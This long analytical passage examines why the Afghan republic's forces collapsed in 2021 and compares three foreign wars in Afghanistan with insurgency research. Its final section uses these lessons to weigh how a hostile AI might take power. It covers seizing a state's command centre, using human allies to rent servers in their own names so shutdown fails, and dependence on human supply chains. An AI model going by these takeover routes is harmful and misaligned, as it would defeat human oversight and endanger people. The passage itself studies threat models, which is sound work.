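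Sadat said American aircraft would now attack only fighters who were shooting at a checkpoint from within 150 metres. Another official remembered the limit as 500 metres. Under either limit, the Taliban could stop firing when an aircraft arrived and start again when it left to refuel. SIGAR could not confirm the rules because parts of the agreement are secret and the Pentagon did not answer its questions about them.

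The Afghan air force tried to fill the gap. It carried out 491 strikes in June 2021, about 16 a day, while also moving troops, supplies and the wounded. But three-quarters of the contractors who maintained its aircraft left between April and June. Alizai said a single bullet could ground a Black Hawk helicopter, and that the contractors used to repair a damaged one within 24 hours. After June, the helicopters had to go to Dubai for repair, which took weeks or months. The share of Black Hawks fit to fly fell from 77 percent in the spring to 39 percent in June.

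Afghan mechanics had been much better at maintaining the air force's older helicopter, the Russian-made Mi-17, than the Black Hawk. Cunningham and Windrem, in *What Happened to the Afghan Air Force?*, explain that the Pentagon decided in 2016 to replace the Mi-17 because Russia had seized Crimea and spare parts were becoming hard to get. The Pentagon estimated that Afghans could have maintained a fleet of Mi-17s without help by 2019, but could not do the same with Black Hawks until 2030.

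Better training was possible. At an air base in the American state of Georgia, instructors on three-year postings taught Afghans to fly the A-29, a light attack aircraft, and then went with them to Afghanistan. By 2018 A-29 pilots were hitting their targets 88 percent of the time. The Pentagon ended the programme after deciding to stop all training of Afghan pilots in the United States, because Afghans kept deserting from an English course in Texas.

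### Outposts without food or ammunition

The army and police were scattered over hundreds, perhaps thousands, of checkpoints. American officers had urged the government for years to move them to fewer, stronger positions around cities and main roads. Ghani resisted because his government feared looking weak, and a former interior minister, Masoud Andarabi, said a Pashtun president could not be seen to abandon Pashtun areas. There was some sense in resisting, since giving up a checkpoint usually meant giving the land around it to the Taliban. Jonathan Schroden, an American military analyst, adds that Ghani could refuse for so long because the Americans kept resupplying the checkpoints.

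The Taliban cut the roads to these positions, so more and more supplies had to go by air. In 2020 officials in Kabul decided to send the Helmand corps cheap coal instead of letting it buy local firewood. Helicopters then had to carry the coal to the checkpoints.

Warehouses often had what the troops needed, but former officials told SIGAR that the ministries did not know where it was. American contractors ran the computerised inventory, partly because Washington feared theft, and Afghan staff had almost no access to it once the contractors left. Outposts could go without supplies as a result. A woman from Jaghatu, in Ghazni province, said that soldiers at one outpost had been surrounded by the Taliban for a week, had run out of food and were drinking rainwater. When the Taliban attacked, the soldiers held out for an hour and a half.

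The government sent its commandos to rescue one position after another. They carried enough supplies for 72 hours, but army commanders often kept them much longer to guard checkpoints, where they ran short like the other troops there.

### Ghost soldiers and unpaid wages

On 8 July Biden said the Afghan forces had nearly 300,000 serving members. Many were "ghosts", people who had deserted, died or never existed but whose names were on the payroll so that somebody else could collect their wages. On 14 August, the day before Kabul fell, the payroll system still listed 112,924 police and recorded 93.5 percent of them as present for duty.

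Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, believed that at least 80 percent of the 300,000 soldiers and police on the books were ghosts, who existed only on the payroll, and put the real number at 40,000 to 50,000. Atta Mohammad Noor, a former governor in the north, guessed that it was between 50,000 and 100,000. Sadat said ghosts were no longer a serious problem in the army. An audit of 175,195 army payroll records found duplicate or invalid identity numbers in fewer than 5 percent, but this kind of check cannot detect a real soldier who has gone home.

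Payenda's figure may be about right for the last weeks, when men were deserting in large numbers, but it is probably too low for the spring. The true strength was certainly far below 300,000, and it varied from place to place. Shortly before the collapse, one official was shocked to learn that Kandahar city was defended by 700 police, not the 14,000 he had believed were there.

Many of the real soldiers and police had not been paid for months. On 1 August Ghani admitted that late wages were a major problem at the front. The Afghanistan scholar Antonio Giustozzi told SIGAR that families usually sent their least promising son into the army for the salary. A son who had joined for the salary had little reason to stay without it.

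### New commanders in the middle of the war

In mid-2020 Ghani's national security adviser, Hamdullah Mohib, replaced about 100 of the country's 364 district police chiefs. Most of the new chiefs were non-commissioned officers from the special forces and intelligence service, and they knew little or nothing about their districts. Rafi Fazel, a former deputy in Mohib's office, said a district police chief was "more like a chieftain". Some of the old chiefs were corrupt, but they could call out local men to fight.

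Ghani replaced most of the top commanders between March and June 2021. He replaced the defence and interior ministers on 19 June, when the Taliban already held 134 districts and were contesting another 178. Many of the appointees were Pashtuns from the east, like Ghani, which angered Tajik officers and politicians. He gave command of the corps in Herat to a general from his tribe. According to Sadat, that general was the first corps commander to surrender with all his equipment.

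Much of this testimony comes from men who had lost their posts or been defeated, and who had a motive to blame President Ghani. Ghani declined to answer SIGAR's questions about the collapse. But the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, also told Congress that the constant changes had damaged the troops' confidence, and that the Americans had not grasped the extent of the damage.

### How one surrender led to the next

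The Taliban usually began by cutting the road to an outpost. They then telephoned its commander or sent village elders to offer him a choice between surrender and death. In Laghman, east of Kabul, elders negotiated for ten days with the men at seven outposts. "Look, your situation is bad — reinforcements aren't coming," one of the elders told them. At least 120 soldiers and police handed over their weapons and walked safely to the provincial capital. On 11 May, a police chief in Wardak gave up after receiving more than ten calls.

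Each surrender left the next outpost in a worse position. The Taliban gained weapons and could move their fighters to other targets, while the neighbouring garrison lost the people most likely to help it. Its men also heard that those who surrendered had gone home alive. A soldier might fight if the neighbouring posts fought too, but once he expected them to give up, staying could get him killed for nothing.

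Rumours had much the same effect as real deals. The Taliban told troops that the United States had secretly agreed to hand over their district, and the secrecy of the Doha annexes made this easier to believe. One senior official said that unpaid police accepted an amnesty and 5,000 afghanis each for the journey home. Soldiers nearby assumed the police had made a deal that would get them killed, so they fled too. At Spin Boldak, on the Pakistani border, some police kept fighting until the Taliban told them over loudspeakers that their commanders had already surrendered.

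Once in power, the Taliban did not always keep their promises to those who had trusted them. In the first ten months of their rule, the United Nations mission in Kabul recorded 160 killings of former officials and members of the security forces.

### The weapons left behind

The Pentagon estimates that $7.12 billion worth of the Afghan forces' equipment was still in the country when the Americans left, about 38 percent of the $18.6 billion the United States had spent on arming and equipping them. The equipment included more than 300,000 weapons and 40,000 vehicles, many of them damaged or worn out. The Pentagon had "low confidence" in its data, partly because the inventory system had crashed early in 2021.

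The Taliban gained fewer usable aircraft than these totals might suggest, because Afghan pilots flew 64 to Uzbekistan and Tajikistan and the Americans disabled most of those at Kabul airport. A few were soon flying again. The Taliban said that about 33 former air force pilots had joined them.

### Did the soldiers refuse to fight?

On 16 August Biden said the United States had given the Afghans every tool they needed but could not give them "the will to fight". Many units did surrender without firing a shot. A former interior minister told SIGAR that "nobody wanted to die for Ghani", and soldiers from other provinces often saw little reason to die for a district that was not their home.

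A former deputy defence minister said that 4,000 members of the security forces were killed and another 1,000 went missing between 1 July and 15 August 2021. That is nearly 90 deaths a day, about three times the average rate Ghani had reported for 2014 to 2019. The figure comes from one official, but even if he doubled the true number, the death rate was still higher than that average.

Schroden also found hard fighting in many parts of the country. Around Taloqan, in the north-east, soldiers and local militias held out for some 40 days before the city fell on 8 August. In Kunduz the fighting lasted for more than a month, and residents saw hungry soldiers who had run out of bread. Biden's description fits many garrisons in the last ten days, but it does not explain why men who had fought for years, and often for weeks that summer, stopped fighting. Most had good reason to think that no help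 was coming.

### The withdrawal and the older weaknesses

SIGAR's interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the American decision to withdraw troops and contractors the "single most important factor" in the collapse. The final report's summary dropped this phrase but still put the decision first, saying that it changed everything Washington, Kabul and the Taliban did afterwards.

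The evidence for this includes the fall in air strikes, the grounded helicopters and Afghan officers' testimony that morale collapsed after Doha. The testimony is weaker evidence because former Afghan officials had an interest in blaming Washington, and SIGAR interviewed no Taliban and got little help from the Pentagon or the State Department. The aircraft records do not depend on anyone's memory, and they show that Afghan forces lost their main advantage just as the Taliban attacked.

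Schroden gives more weight to causes that predated Biden's announcement. The government had been losing territory since 2015, commanders stole from their men, and the Pentagon had known about the problems with supply and leadership for years. He also rejects General Milley's claim that the army collapsed in 11 days, since the surrenders had been spreading for more than three months. Schroden had expected the forces to hold out into 2022. He later concluded that he had given too much weight to troop numbers and equipment and too little to morale.

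These accounts agree about most of the facts. The government had held nearly all its cities for six years while American aircraft could defend them, despite the same corrupt commanders and poor supply system. The American withdrawal therefore best explains why the collapse came in 2021, while the older weaknesses explain why the army could not survive it, unlike Najibullah's army after the Soviet withdrawal.

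### Why Najibullah's army lasted longer

Najibullah's army also had ghost soldiers, mass desertion and a foreign patron that wanted to leave, yet it survived for three years after Soviet troops left. Thomas Barfield told SIGAR that Najibullah's leadership was largely the reason. Najibullah hired former enemies, while Ghani spent years trying to weaken regional strongmen such as Dostum and Atta Noor, then needed them in the summer of 2021. They complained that he sent their men too little ammunition and pay. Mohib replied that arming them could have started a civil war, and that they had exaggerated their strength. Several of them fled early and their militias broke up, which supports his claim about their strength.

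Najibullah also had more time to prepare. Moscow first told Kabul of its withdrawal plans more than three years before the last Soviet troops left. Ghani had 14 months between the Doha agreement and Biden's announcement, but he used them badly because he did not believe the Americans would go. American officials had encouraged this belief by calling the agreement conditional, and some members of Congress told him privately that the troops might stay. Andarabi said the Afghan intelligence service warned Ghani of the withdrawal five days before Biden announced it, but the vice-president dismissed the warning as an American plot. Ghani did not announce a new security plan until 26 July.

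Leadership probably mattered less than supplies. Moscow kept sending Najibullah fuel, food, weapons and ammunition that his army knew how to use. Washington also promised to keep paying for the Afghan forces, but it withdrew the mechanics and supply staff without whom much of the equipment was useless. When Moscow stopped its deliveries, Najibullah fell within four months, about as long as Ghani lasted after Biden's announcement.

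The enemy's treatment of prisoners may also have mattered. The killing of prisoners at Jalalabad had given Najibullah's garrison there a reason to fight on. In 2021 the Taliban let many soldiers go home, sometimes with money for the journey, which gave the next garrison less reason to fight.

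## Terrain, refuge, outside supply and will compared across wars

Najibullah's army outlasted Ghani's largely because its supplies kept coming. Whole occupations are harder to compare because they differed in so many ways, but comparing them rules out some popular explanations.

| | Britain, 1839–42 | Britain, 1878–81 | Soviet Union, 1979–89 | United States, 2001–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak troops | About 20,000 | About 40,000 | About 124,000 | About 110,000, plus 40,000 allies |
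| Occupier's deaths | Probably most of the 16,500 soldiers and followers who left Kabul, and others elsewhere | About 1,850 from fighting, over 8,000 from disease | 13,833 (official) to 26,000 | Over 2,450 Americans and 1,100 allies |
| Refuge across a border | None that mattered much | None that mattered much | Pakistan, and to a lesser extent Iran | Pakistan |
| Insurgents' outside supplier | None | None | United States, Saudi Arabia, Pakistan | Pakistan, on most of the evidence |
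| Client government | Shuja survived the garrison's departure by three months | Yakub abdicated, but Abdur Rahman ruled until he died in 1901 | Najibullah lasted three years, until Soviet supplies stopped | The republic fell before the last American troops left |

Some conditions were the same in every war. The invaders were mostly not Muslims, the country was mountainous, and the villages had weapons. The first ruler each invader installed had little support of his own in the countryside, with the partial exception of Karzai. Each invading government eventually decided to leave.

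Afghan fighters had neither refuge abroad nor outside supply in either British war. No great power armed the rebels of 1841, and Russia turned Sher Ali down when he asked for help in 1878. Afghans could therefore make an occupation fail without foreign weapons, but they probably needed them to keep fighting an army that kept beating them. British troops were back in Kabul eight months after the retreat of 1842, and in 1880 they routed Ayub within weeks of Maiwand. The mujahideen and the Taliban, who had both refuge and supply, lost battles for years but were still fighting when the foreign armies left.

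The occupiers' losses are a poor predictor of when they gave up. The Soviet Union lost several times as many soldiers as the United States, in less than half the time, and very few Americans were still dying when the United States agreed to withdraw.

### Unequal stakes

The political scientist Andrew Mack set out the best-known general theory of such defeats in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975), which discusses the French in Algeria and the Americans in Vietnam. Neither France's nor America's survival was at risk, so each fought a limited war that had to compete with its other goals for money, lives and attention. Their opponents had far more to lose. If the stronger side does not win quickly, pressure to stop builds at home, from voters in a democracy or rival members of the elite in a dictatorship, and that side can lose the war without being defeated on the battlefield.

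This describes the Afghan withdrawals quite well. The British government was considering withdrawal in 1840, before anyone had attacked the Kabul garrison. In 1986 the Soviet army's chief thought his troops could maintain the stalemate, but Gorbachev did not want to spend more years on the war.

Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, raises three objections to Mack's theory. First, powerful states often treat a minor war as vital because they fear for their reputation or expect one loss to lead to another. He thinks Soviet leaders did this in Afghanistan, and Gromyko's insistence in March 1979 that "under no circumstances may we lose Afghanistan" supports him. Second, the theory does not explain why some unequal wars end quickly while others drag on. Third, weak sides have won more often over time, even when the gap in power was equally large, and unequal stakes alone cannot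 explain this trend.

The Afghan wars suggest that a great power's stakes do little to predict how long it will stay unless one also knows what the war costs each year. The Soviet Union shared a border with Afghanistan and had more at stake there than the United States did, yet it left after nine years and the Americans stayed for twenty. The United States was much richer, and its war was a lighter burden.

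Afghans fought on both sides of the war, so Mack's account of a weak side fighting for survival is also too simple for Afghanistan. The Afghans who served in the republic's army and police had more at stake than any American.

### Mismatched strategies

Arreguín-Toft argues that the weak win when the two sides fight in different ways. He studied about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other. He measured power by multiplying population by the size of the armed forces, then halved the stronger side's figure to allow for its commitments elsewhere.

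He then sorted strategies into direct ones, which aim to destroy the enemy's forces, and indirect ones, which aim to break the enemy's will. The weaker side's indirect strategy is guerrilla war, and the stronger side's is what he calls barbarism, mainly the systematic targeting of civilians. The stronger side won 76 percent of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63 percent of those in which the approaches differed. Wars with differing approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years instead of 2.7. Their share of all wars rose from about 6 percent in the first half of the nineteenth century to 22 percent after 1950, which would help explain why the weaker side was winning more often.

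The American war fits this theory, since a conventional army fought guerrillas and failed. The Soviet war is a problem for the theory because the Soviets failed even though they destroyed crops and villages. This was barbarism by Arreguín-Toft's definition, and the stronger side should win when it uses barbarism against guerrillas. He argues that barbarism works by destroying the guerrillas' sanctuary or their support among the population, which may explain why it failed here. The Soviets emptied much of the countryside, but the people they drove out went to Pakistan, where the resistance could feed and recruit them.

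His results depend heavily on how he classified each war. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, and assigned a single strategy to wars that involved several. He acknowledges that records of many colonial and civil wars give neither troop numbers nor strategies. Critics add that he mixed guerrilla wars with conventional wars and urban revolts, and that his simple comparisons could not separate the effect of strategy from that of terrain or type of government.

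### Mechanised armies

Jason Lyall and Isaiah Wilson's *Rage Against the Machines* (2009) covers 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths and at least 100 casualties on each side. Great powers won 81 percent of these wars before the First World War but only 40 percent afterwards.

Lyall and Wilson attribute much of the decline to vehicles. Nineteenth-century soldiers bought or seized their food locally, so they had to deal with the inhabitants and learned who they were. A modern army brings its own supplies and drives past the inhabitants, so it has trouble telling insurgents from civilians and punishes the wrong people.

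To test this, they ranked armies by the number of soldiers per armoured vehicle in the year before each war. In wars after 1917, going from the least to the most mechanised group cut the expected chance of victory by about half, though the margin of error ran from 7 to 89 percent. After 1945, governments that used more than 25 helicopters won 4 of 32 wars, while the others won 41 of 103. The helicopter result is less convincing, because governments may send helicopters mainly to wars they already find difficult.

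Two of their other results bear more directly on Afghanistan. After 1917, the government's expected chance of winning was 87 percent lower against insurgents who had both a refuge and foreign aid than against insurgents who had neither. Being a foreign occupier reduced it by 59 percent.

Mechanisation could explain some of what went wrong in the Soviet and American wars, including American reliance on men like Sherzai to identify the enemy. But the British garrison of 1841 had no vehicles, and Burnes, who lived among Afghans in the city, ignored their warnings. The value of mechanised forces is still debated. Defenders stress how much better they fight, while critics stress how little they learn about the population (Mehrl 2023, *Rage and the Machines?*).

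In *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, the political scientist Paul MacDonald (2013) argues that colonial powers won in the nineteenth century because of politics rather than force structure or strategy. They had strong political will, local collaborators, little interference from other powers and the freedom to choose which wars to fight. Their twentieth-century successors had apathetic publics, hostile superpowers and fewer local collaborators. Empire had also become less profitable and less legitimate.

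Britain's second Afghan war fits MacDonald's argument well. Russia stayed out, Abdur Rahman was willing to deal, and Britain could give up Kandahar when holding it looked too expensive. The argument explains the disaster of 1841–42 less well, when no outside power was supplying Britain's opponents either.

The nineteenth-century record may also misstate how well governments did. Lyall and Wilson found 105 insurgencies before 1900 but think they missed many, especially where the government wiped out the rebels and nobody wrote much down. Adding those would make the decline in governments' success rate since then steeper. Nearly half of their 286 wars appear in none of the four older data sets they drew on, so researchers who start from a different list could well get different results.

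### Refuge and foreign sponsors

RAND's *How Insurgencies End* (2010), by Ben Connable and Martin Libicki, examined 89 insurgencies. Half lasted more than about ten years, and governments' chances of winning improved slightly with time. This counts against the saying that guerrillas win by not losing.

Insurgents with a refuge won 23 of 52 wars, and those without one won 3 of 22. RAND describes these 74 wars as having a clear result, but its totals list only 54 such wars, so the figures must include some with mixed outcomes. Insurgents with no state sponsor won 3 wars and lost 18.

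Insurgents seemed to gain no advantage from refuge in a country that did not want them there. This is based on only 14 cases, but it suggests that the host's help matters more than the refuge itself. Pakistan fits this pattern, since the ISI actively supported the insurgents.

Governments also tend to lose if outside support stops in the middle of a campaign, according to a summary of the findings in the trade publication Inside Defense. Najibullah's government in 1992 and Ghani's in 2021 fit this pattern. Partial democracies did especially badly, winning one war and losing seven, while full democracies won all nine of their wars that had a clear result. RAND's explanation is that partial democracies neither address people's grievances nor repress them effectively.

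Connable and Libicki warn that these are correlations. A foreign state may prefer to back insurgents who already look likely to win, and the researchers' judgement shaped many of the classifications.

A separate RAND study, *Victory has a thousand fathers* (2010), compared 30 insurgencies fought between 1978 and 2008. The best single predictor of a government's success was whether it could cut off the insurgents' recruits, weapons and money. The balance of good and bad government practices predicted all 30 outcomes correctly, but the researchers knew who had won when they assessed the practices, which makes the result less impressive. Paul, Clarke and Grill (2012) add in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis of 30 Insurgencies, 1978-2008* that repression often won a phase of a war but usually not the war. The Soviet campaign of 1985 is a plausible example. RAND has since largely replaced the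 study with one of 71 insurgencies, which its lead author introduced in The Strategist's *Paths to victory in the Australian defence and security context* (2013).

### Do mountains help insurgents win?

The usual source for the importance of terrain is a 2003 study by James Fearon and David Laitin of 127 civil wars between 1945 and 1999. They found that a country about half covered in mountains had roughly twice the risk of civil war of a similar country with none. They studied why wars begin, but writers often cite them as if they had shown who wins.

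Lyall and Wilson compared the outcomes of 286 wars with the average altitude of each area of fighting and found no sign that height favoured the insurgents. Altitude is a crude measure, since a high plateau can be easy to cross and a low jungle very difficult. It also doesn't capture what mattered in Afghanistan, the few passes that carried most of the traffic. But if mountains were as decisive as people often assume, some effect should have shown up across so many wars.

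### Twenty for every thousand

American planners have often used a rule that a counterinsurgency needs at least 20 security personnel for every 1,000 inhabitants. The count includes local soldiers and police as well as foreign troops. James Quinlivan, a RAND analyst, popularised the figure in the 1990s, drawing on cases such as the British campaigns in Malaya and Northern Ireland. The US Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual repeated it but warned that the right number depends on the situation. The ratio uses population because the work is mostly protecting and watching people, and because there are usually too few insurgents to count reliably.

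For Afghanistan the arithmetic looks like this, with rough population figures and Afghan forces at their strength on paper or, for the surge, at their target size:

| | Foreign troops | Afghan forces | Population | Per 1,000 | Needed for 20 per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet war, 1988 | 100,000 | 302,000 | 16.5 million (pre-war) | 24 | 330,000 |
| American surge | 150,000 | 352,000 | 30 million | 17 | 600,000 |
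| Spring 2021 | 2,500 | 300,000 | 40 million | 8 | 800,000 |

Nobody counted Afghanistan's population in the nineteenth century, but the 20,000 troops of 1839 would have met the standard only in a country of about a million people.

The Soviets and their client therefore passed the test on paper. Using Grau's estimate of the Afghan army's real strength instead of the official figure lowers the ratio to just under 20 per 1,000. The true ratio was probably higher, because about a third of the pre-war population had left the country. Yet by Najibullah's count, his government controlled only about a quarter of the villages. In 2021, the ratio was far too low even counting the ghost soldiers. If the finance minister was right that only 40,000 to 50,000 men existed, it was little more than 1 per 1,000.

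Research on other wars gives the rule little support. In a 2011 study of 171 campaigns since the First World War, the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman found that larger forces did somewhat better, but that neither 20 troops per 1,000 residents nor any other threshold separated the winners from the losers. Ratios of soldiers to guerrillas are also unreliable predictors of victory. According to RAND, Cuba's army of at least 30,000 attacked about 300 full-time fighters under Fidel Castro in 1958. The army outnumbered them by about a hundred to one, but it fell apart within months.

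More troops would still have helped in some places, since the surge pushed the Taliban out of parts of Helmand. But a count of people in uniform gives the same weight to police who rob a village as to police who protect it.

### The Taliban as a test

The Taliban have held the same mountains since 2021 and control more of the country than any Afghan government had for decades. Their ban on growing opium poppies is a good test of whether villagers obey them. The United States spent billions of dollars fighting the opium trade and never came close to stopping it. The Taliban announced their ban in April 2022, and the United Nations drugs office found that the area planted with poppies fell by 95 percent in 2023. Farmers resisted in some places, and in 2024 people in the north-eastern province of Badakhshan clashed with the men sent to destroy their crops.

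The Taliban would need between 744,000 and 972,000 soldiers and police to meet the rule of thumb, depending on the population estimate. Their forces are almost certainly much smaller.

The Taliban's most prominent armed opponent is the National Resistance Front, which began in the Panjshir under Ahmad Massoud, the son of the commander who fought the Soviets there. After losing the valley in September 2021, the Front turned to ambushes and small attacks, and it has not held territory since. Its leaders moved abroad, mainly to Tajikistan, which let them stay but gave them nothing like the bases, weapons and recruits that Pakistan gave the fighters who opposed the Soviets. The Afghan branch of the Islamic State has carried out deadlier attacks, but it does not govern any districts either.

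In late 2026 the Taliban still governed Afghanistan, and no rival administration had emerged inside the country. Pakistan was bombing the Taliban and negotiating with them.

The Panjshir is as narrow and steep as it was in the 1980s, but the younger Massoud lost it in weeks. This is strong evidence that terrain alone does not explain why great powers failed to hold Afghanistan. The evidence that refuge and outside supply made the difference is good but less conclusive, because much else had changed. Unlike the Soviets, the Taliban are Afghans and Muslims and were not going to leave. They had captured a large arsenal, and after more than forty years of war many people who disliked them were too tired or too poor to fight. Abdur Rahman had also controlled the mountains while no neighbour armed his opponents, so this has happened at least twice.

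A better test of how much outside support matters would come if Pakistan gave the Front bases and weapons on the scale it once gave the mujahideen. If the Taliban still kept the north-east, such support would look less important than it does now.

### Which explanations have the best evidence

The evidence is strongest for the importance of outside support, to governments as well as insurgents. Lyall and Wilson's statistics and both RAND studies link it to outcomes, and the Afghan cases are consistent with that. It is much harder to say whether refuge or supply matters more, because Pakistan provided both and Lyall and Wilson combined them in one measure.

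The next explanation is the occupier's limited stake in the country. It fits every withdrawal, and Soviet and British records show that officials weighed the burden of staying against what they would gain. But nobody has a good way to measure will before a war ends, so it is easy to conclude afterwards that whoever left had too little of it.

The evidence for blaming foreign rule and bad government is almost as good. Occupiers did worse across many wars, and Afghans rebelled for specific reasons, such as the cut in the Ghilzai chiefs' payments in 1841 and the abuses of strongmen after 2001. But other Afghan governments were cruel or corrupt without falling.

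Force size and mechanisation probably matter somewhat, though the estimates have wide margins of error. Terrain is the least supported explanation of who wins. It made every campaign slower and more expensive, which contributed to governments' eventual decisions to leave, but Afghan rulers have managed to control the same mountains.

The British, Soviet and American wars in Afghanistan cannot establish how terrain, refuge, outside supply and will rank in importance. In every case a foreign army faced armed villages in the same mountains, so comparing the wars cannot show what would have happened without any one of these conditions. No modern invader fought a long war there with the border closed, or kept several hundred thousand of its own troops in the country. The wars were also not independent, because some commanders who had fought the Soviets with American support, such as Jalaluddin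 Haqqani, later fought the Americans.

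## Which of these obstacles a hostile AI would face

Afghanistan sometimes comes up in arguments about whether AI could take over the world. A hostile AI is an AI system, or many acting together, trying to take power from humanity against its wishes. Nobody has fought a war against one, so both sides rely on analogies with human conquests.

### How Afghanistan entered the debate

Much of the discussion is about decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one AI project could get such a lead even if AI took years to transform the world. He thought a thirty-year lead in technology had probably been enough for world domination since the Industrial Revolution, so if AI made progress ten to a hundred times faster, a lead of four months to three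 years might be enough.

One reader responded with the example of Afghanistan. Most of the serious weapons there in 2001 were left over from the Soviet war, so the Americans had a lead of nearly thirty years in weaponry, yet they still suffered a political defeat. The reader concluded that nobody can judge a power's capability without knowing its goals. Kokotajlo agreed about Afghanistan, but neither he nor the reader was sure what it meant for AI.

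American forces drove the Taliban from the cities in two months, but in twenty years they could not make the countryside obey the government in Kabul.

Kokotajlo later withdrew a different part of his argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that as everyone's progress speeds up, a leader's head start shrinks in months, unless the leader makes much of that progress itself. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He added that he had only ever pictured a company gaining control of the American government from inside, not fighting it, and that the company's own AI would probably have taken over the company first.

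Kokotajlo's 2020 essay about three European conquerors draws almost the opposite lesson from the one Afghanistan suggests. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire with 168 soldiers and captured its emperor at their first meeting. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand Portuguese troops, and by 1513 had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean. Kokotajlo attributes their success to somewhat better weapons and skilful diplomacy, and thinks an AI might not need a much larger advantage than theirs.

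Readers objected that European diseases were the main reason the Spaniards conquered the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that disease had not helped Afonso, and that an empire that had lost nine-tenths of its people would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards. But he accepted that a small force may need some disorder to exploit.

How these societies were governed probably explains part of the difference from Afghanistan. The Aztec and Inca empires had rulers whose capture paralysed many of their subjects, and resentful peoples ready to join an invader. The Spanish did much worse against the Mapuche of southern Chile, who had no emperor to seize and stayed independent until the nineteenth century. Afonso wanted only ports, much as the older empires in Afghanistan wanted only cities and roads.

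Most modern states are more like the Inca empire than the Afghan countryside in that their soldiers and officials take orders from a recognised centre. An AI that controlled the centre could get many people to obey its orders, at least until they found out who was giving them.

### The reassuring argument

The argument that Afghanistan should make people less worried about AI goes roughly like this:

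1. Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States were far stronger than the Afghans who fought them.
2. None of them could hold the country with its own troops.
3. They failed because of obstacles that greater strength did not remove, such as refuge across the border and weak local allies.
4. An AI adversary would face the same obstacles across the whole world.
5. So even an AI much stronger than humanity might fail to hold the world.

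The history in this argument is mostly sound, though Britain did get much of what it wanted through a paid amir, and the Taliban now hold the same mountains. The step from Afghanistan to AI is doubtful. Some obstacles would be worse for an AI than for any human army, while others might disappear. The conclusion is also about holding the world, which an AI might not need to do to take power.

### Terrain

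People could hide from an AI in many places. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, began a study hypothesizing that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe out. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, he calculates that a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He also thinks some people would survive if an AI fired every nuclear weapon. But his team could not rule out extinction. It concluded that a combination of engineered diseases might kill nearly everyone, though the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. It also concluded that enough of the strongest greenhouse gases could make the planet uninhabitable.

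Surviving is much easier than resisting. Massoud's fighters in the Panjshir were a threat to the Soviet army because the valley opened close to its supply road. People hiding far from any power station or data centre could do an AI little harm, and it could leave them alone, much as the Mughals left the mountain tribes.

People hiding from an AI might not survive for long even if it left them alone. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that an AI in full control could keep expanding its industry until factories and waste heat had ruined their hiding places. This assumes that the AI is far more capable than people and doesn't care about them.

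Geography is also a problem for the AI. Its chips sit in large buildings that cannot move and need constant electricity and cooling, and people live and work around them. A technician in a data centre can reach the off switch, whereas Afghans could not reach the factories that armed the invaders.

Holden Karnofsky, in Cold Takes in 2022, accepts that people could attack or shut down the few areas where most of the servers are. He expects a hostile AI to prepare for this, for example by having human allies rent property and servers in their own names. Software can move much faster than an army, but it needs suitable chips wherever it goes, and large numbers of them to run many copies.

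Shutting down data centres would hurt people too, since hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on computers. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes cases where regaining control would be "extremely costly" from those where it would be "impossible". Most cases probably belong in the first group while AI runs mainly in buildings that people can reach, but hesitation could move them into the second. The British in Kabul may have lost their best chance to stop the uprising of 1841 by waiting a few hours.

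### Supply

The Soviet army depended on one road through the Salang tunnel. A hostile AI in 2026 would depend on much of the human economy, because people still mine the raw materials for chips, run the chip factories and repair the power lines.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debate how long AI will depend on people. Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. She calls AI self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. In a January 2026 essay, she thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten. Lee, a journalist who has covered self-driving cars for years, gives it less than a 10 percent chance within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

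Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about the physical world. Lee thinks robots' hands are still far worse than human ones, and that a robot that needs repairs every week is not much use. He also thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, because much of the knowledge is in the workers' heads. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on exactly those jobs, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are held back more by their software than by their bodies. If she is right, progress could be fast, since software has been improving much faster than hardware.

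Few humanoid robots exist so far, and estimates of how many conflict. Vedomosti's *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm Counterpoint that manufacturers shipped over 16,000 worldwide in the third quarter of 2026. According to HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*, this brought the year's total above 38,000, and most of the growth came from theme parks, shops and other public venues. But Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) quotes a Chinese industry official who said China alone had shipped more than 40,000 by the end of June. Counterpoint's figures imply only about 22,000 worldwide in those six months.

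Either way, Cotra's estimate includes hundreds of human workers for every humanoid robot shipped this year. Exponential growth could close this gap sooner than it seems. If manufacturers made 50,000 robots in 2026 and doubled production every year, they would have made more than ten million by the end of 2033. Many of the early ones would have worn out by then, and ten million clumsy robots could not replace ten million skilled workers. But most of the machines that replace workers probably won't look like people. Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, in mines, crawl spaces and other scattered places.

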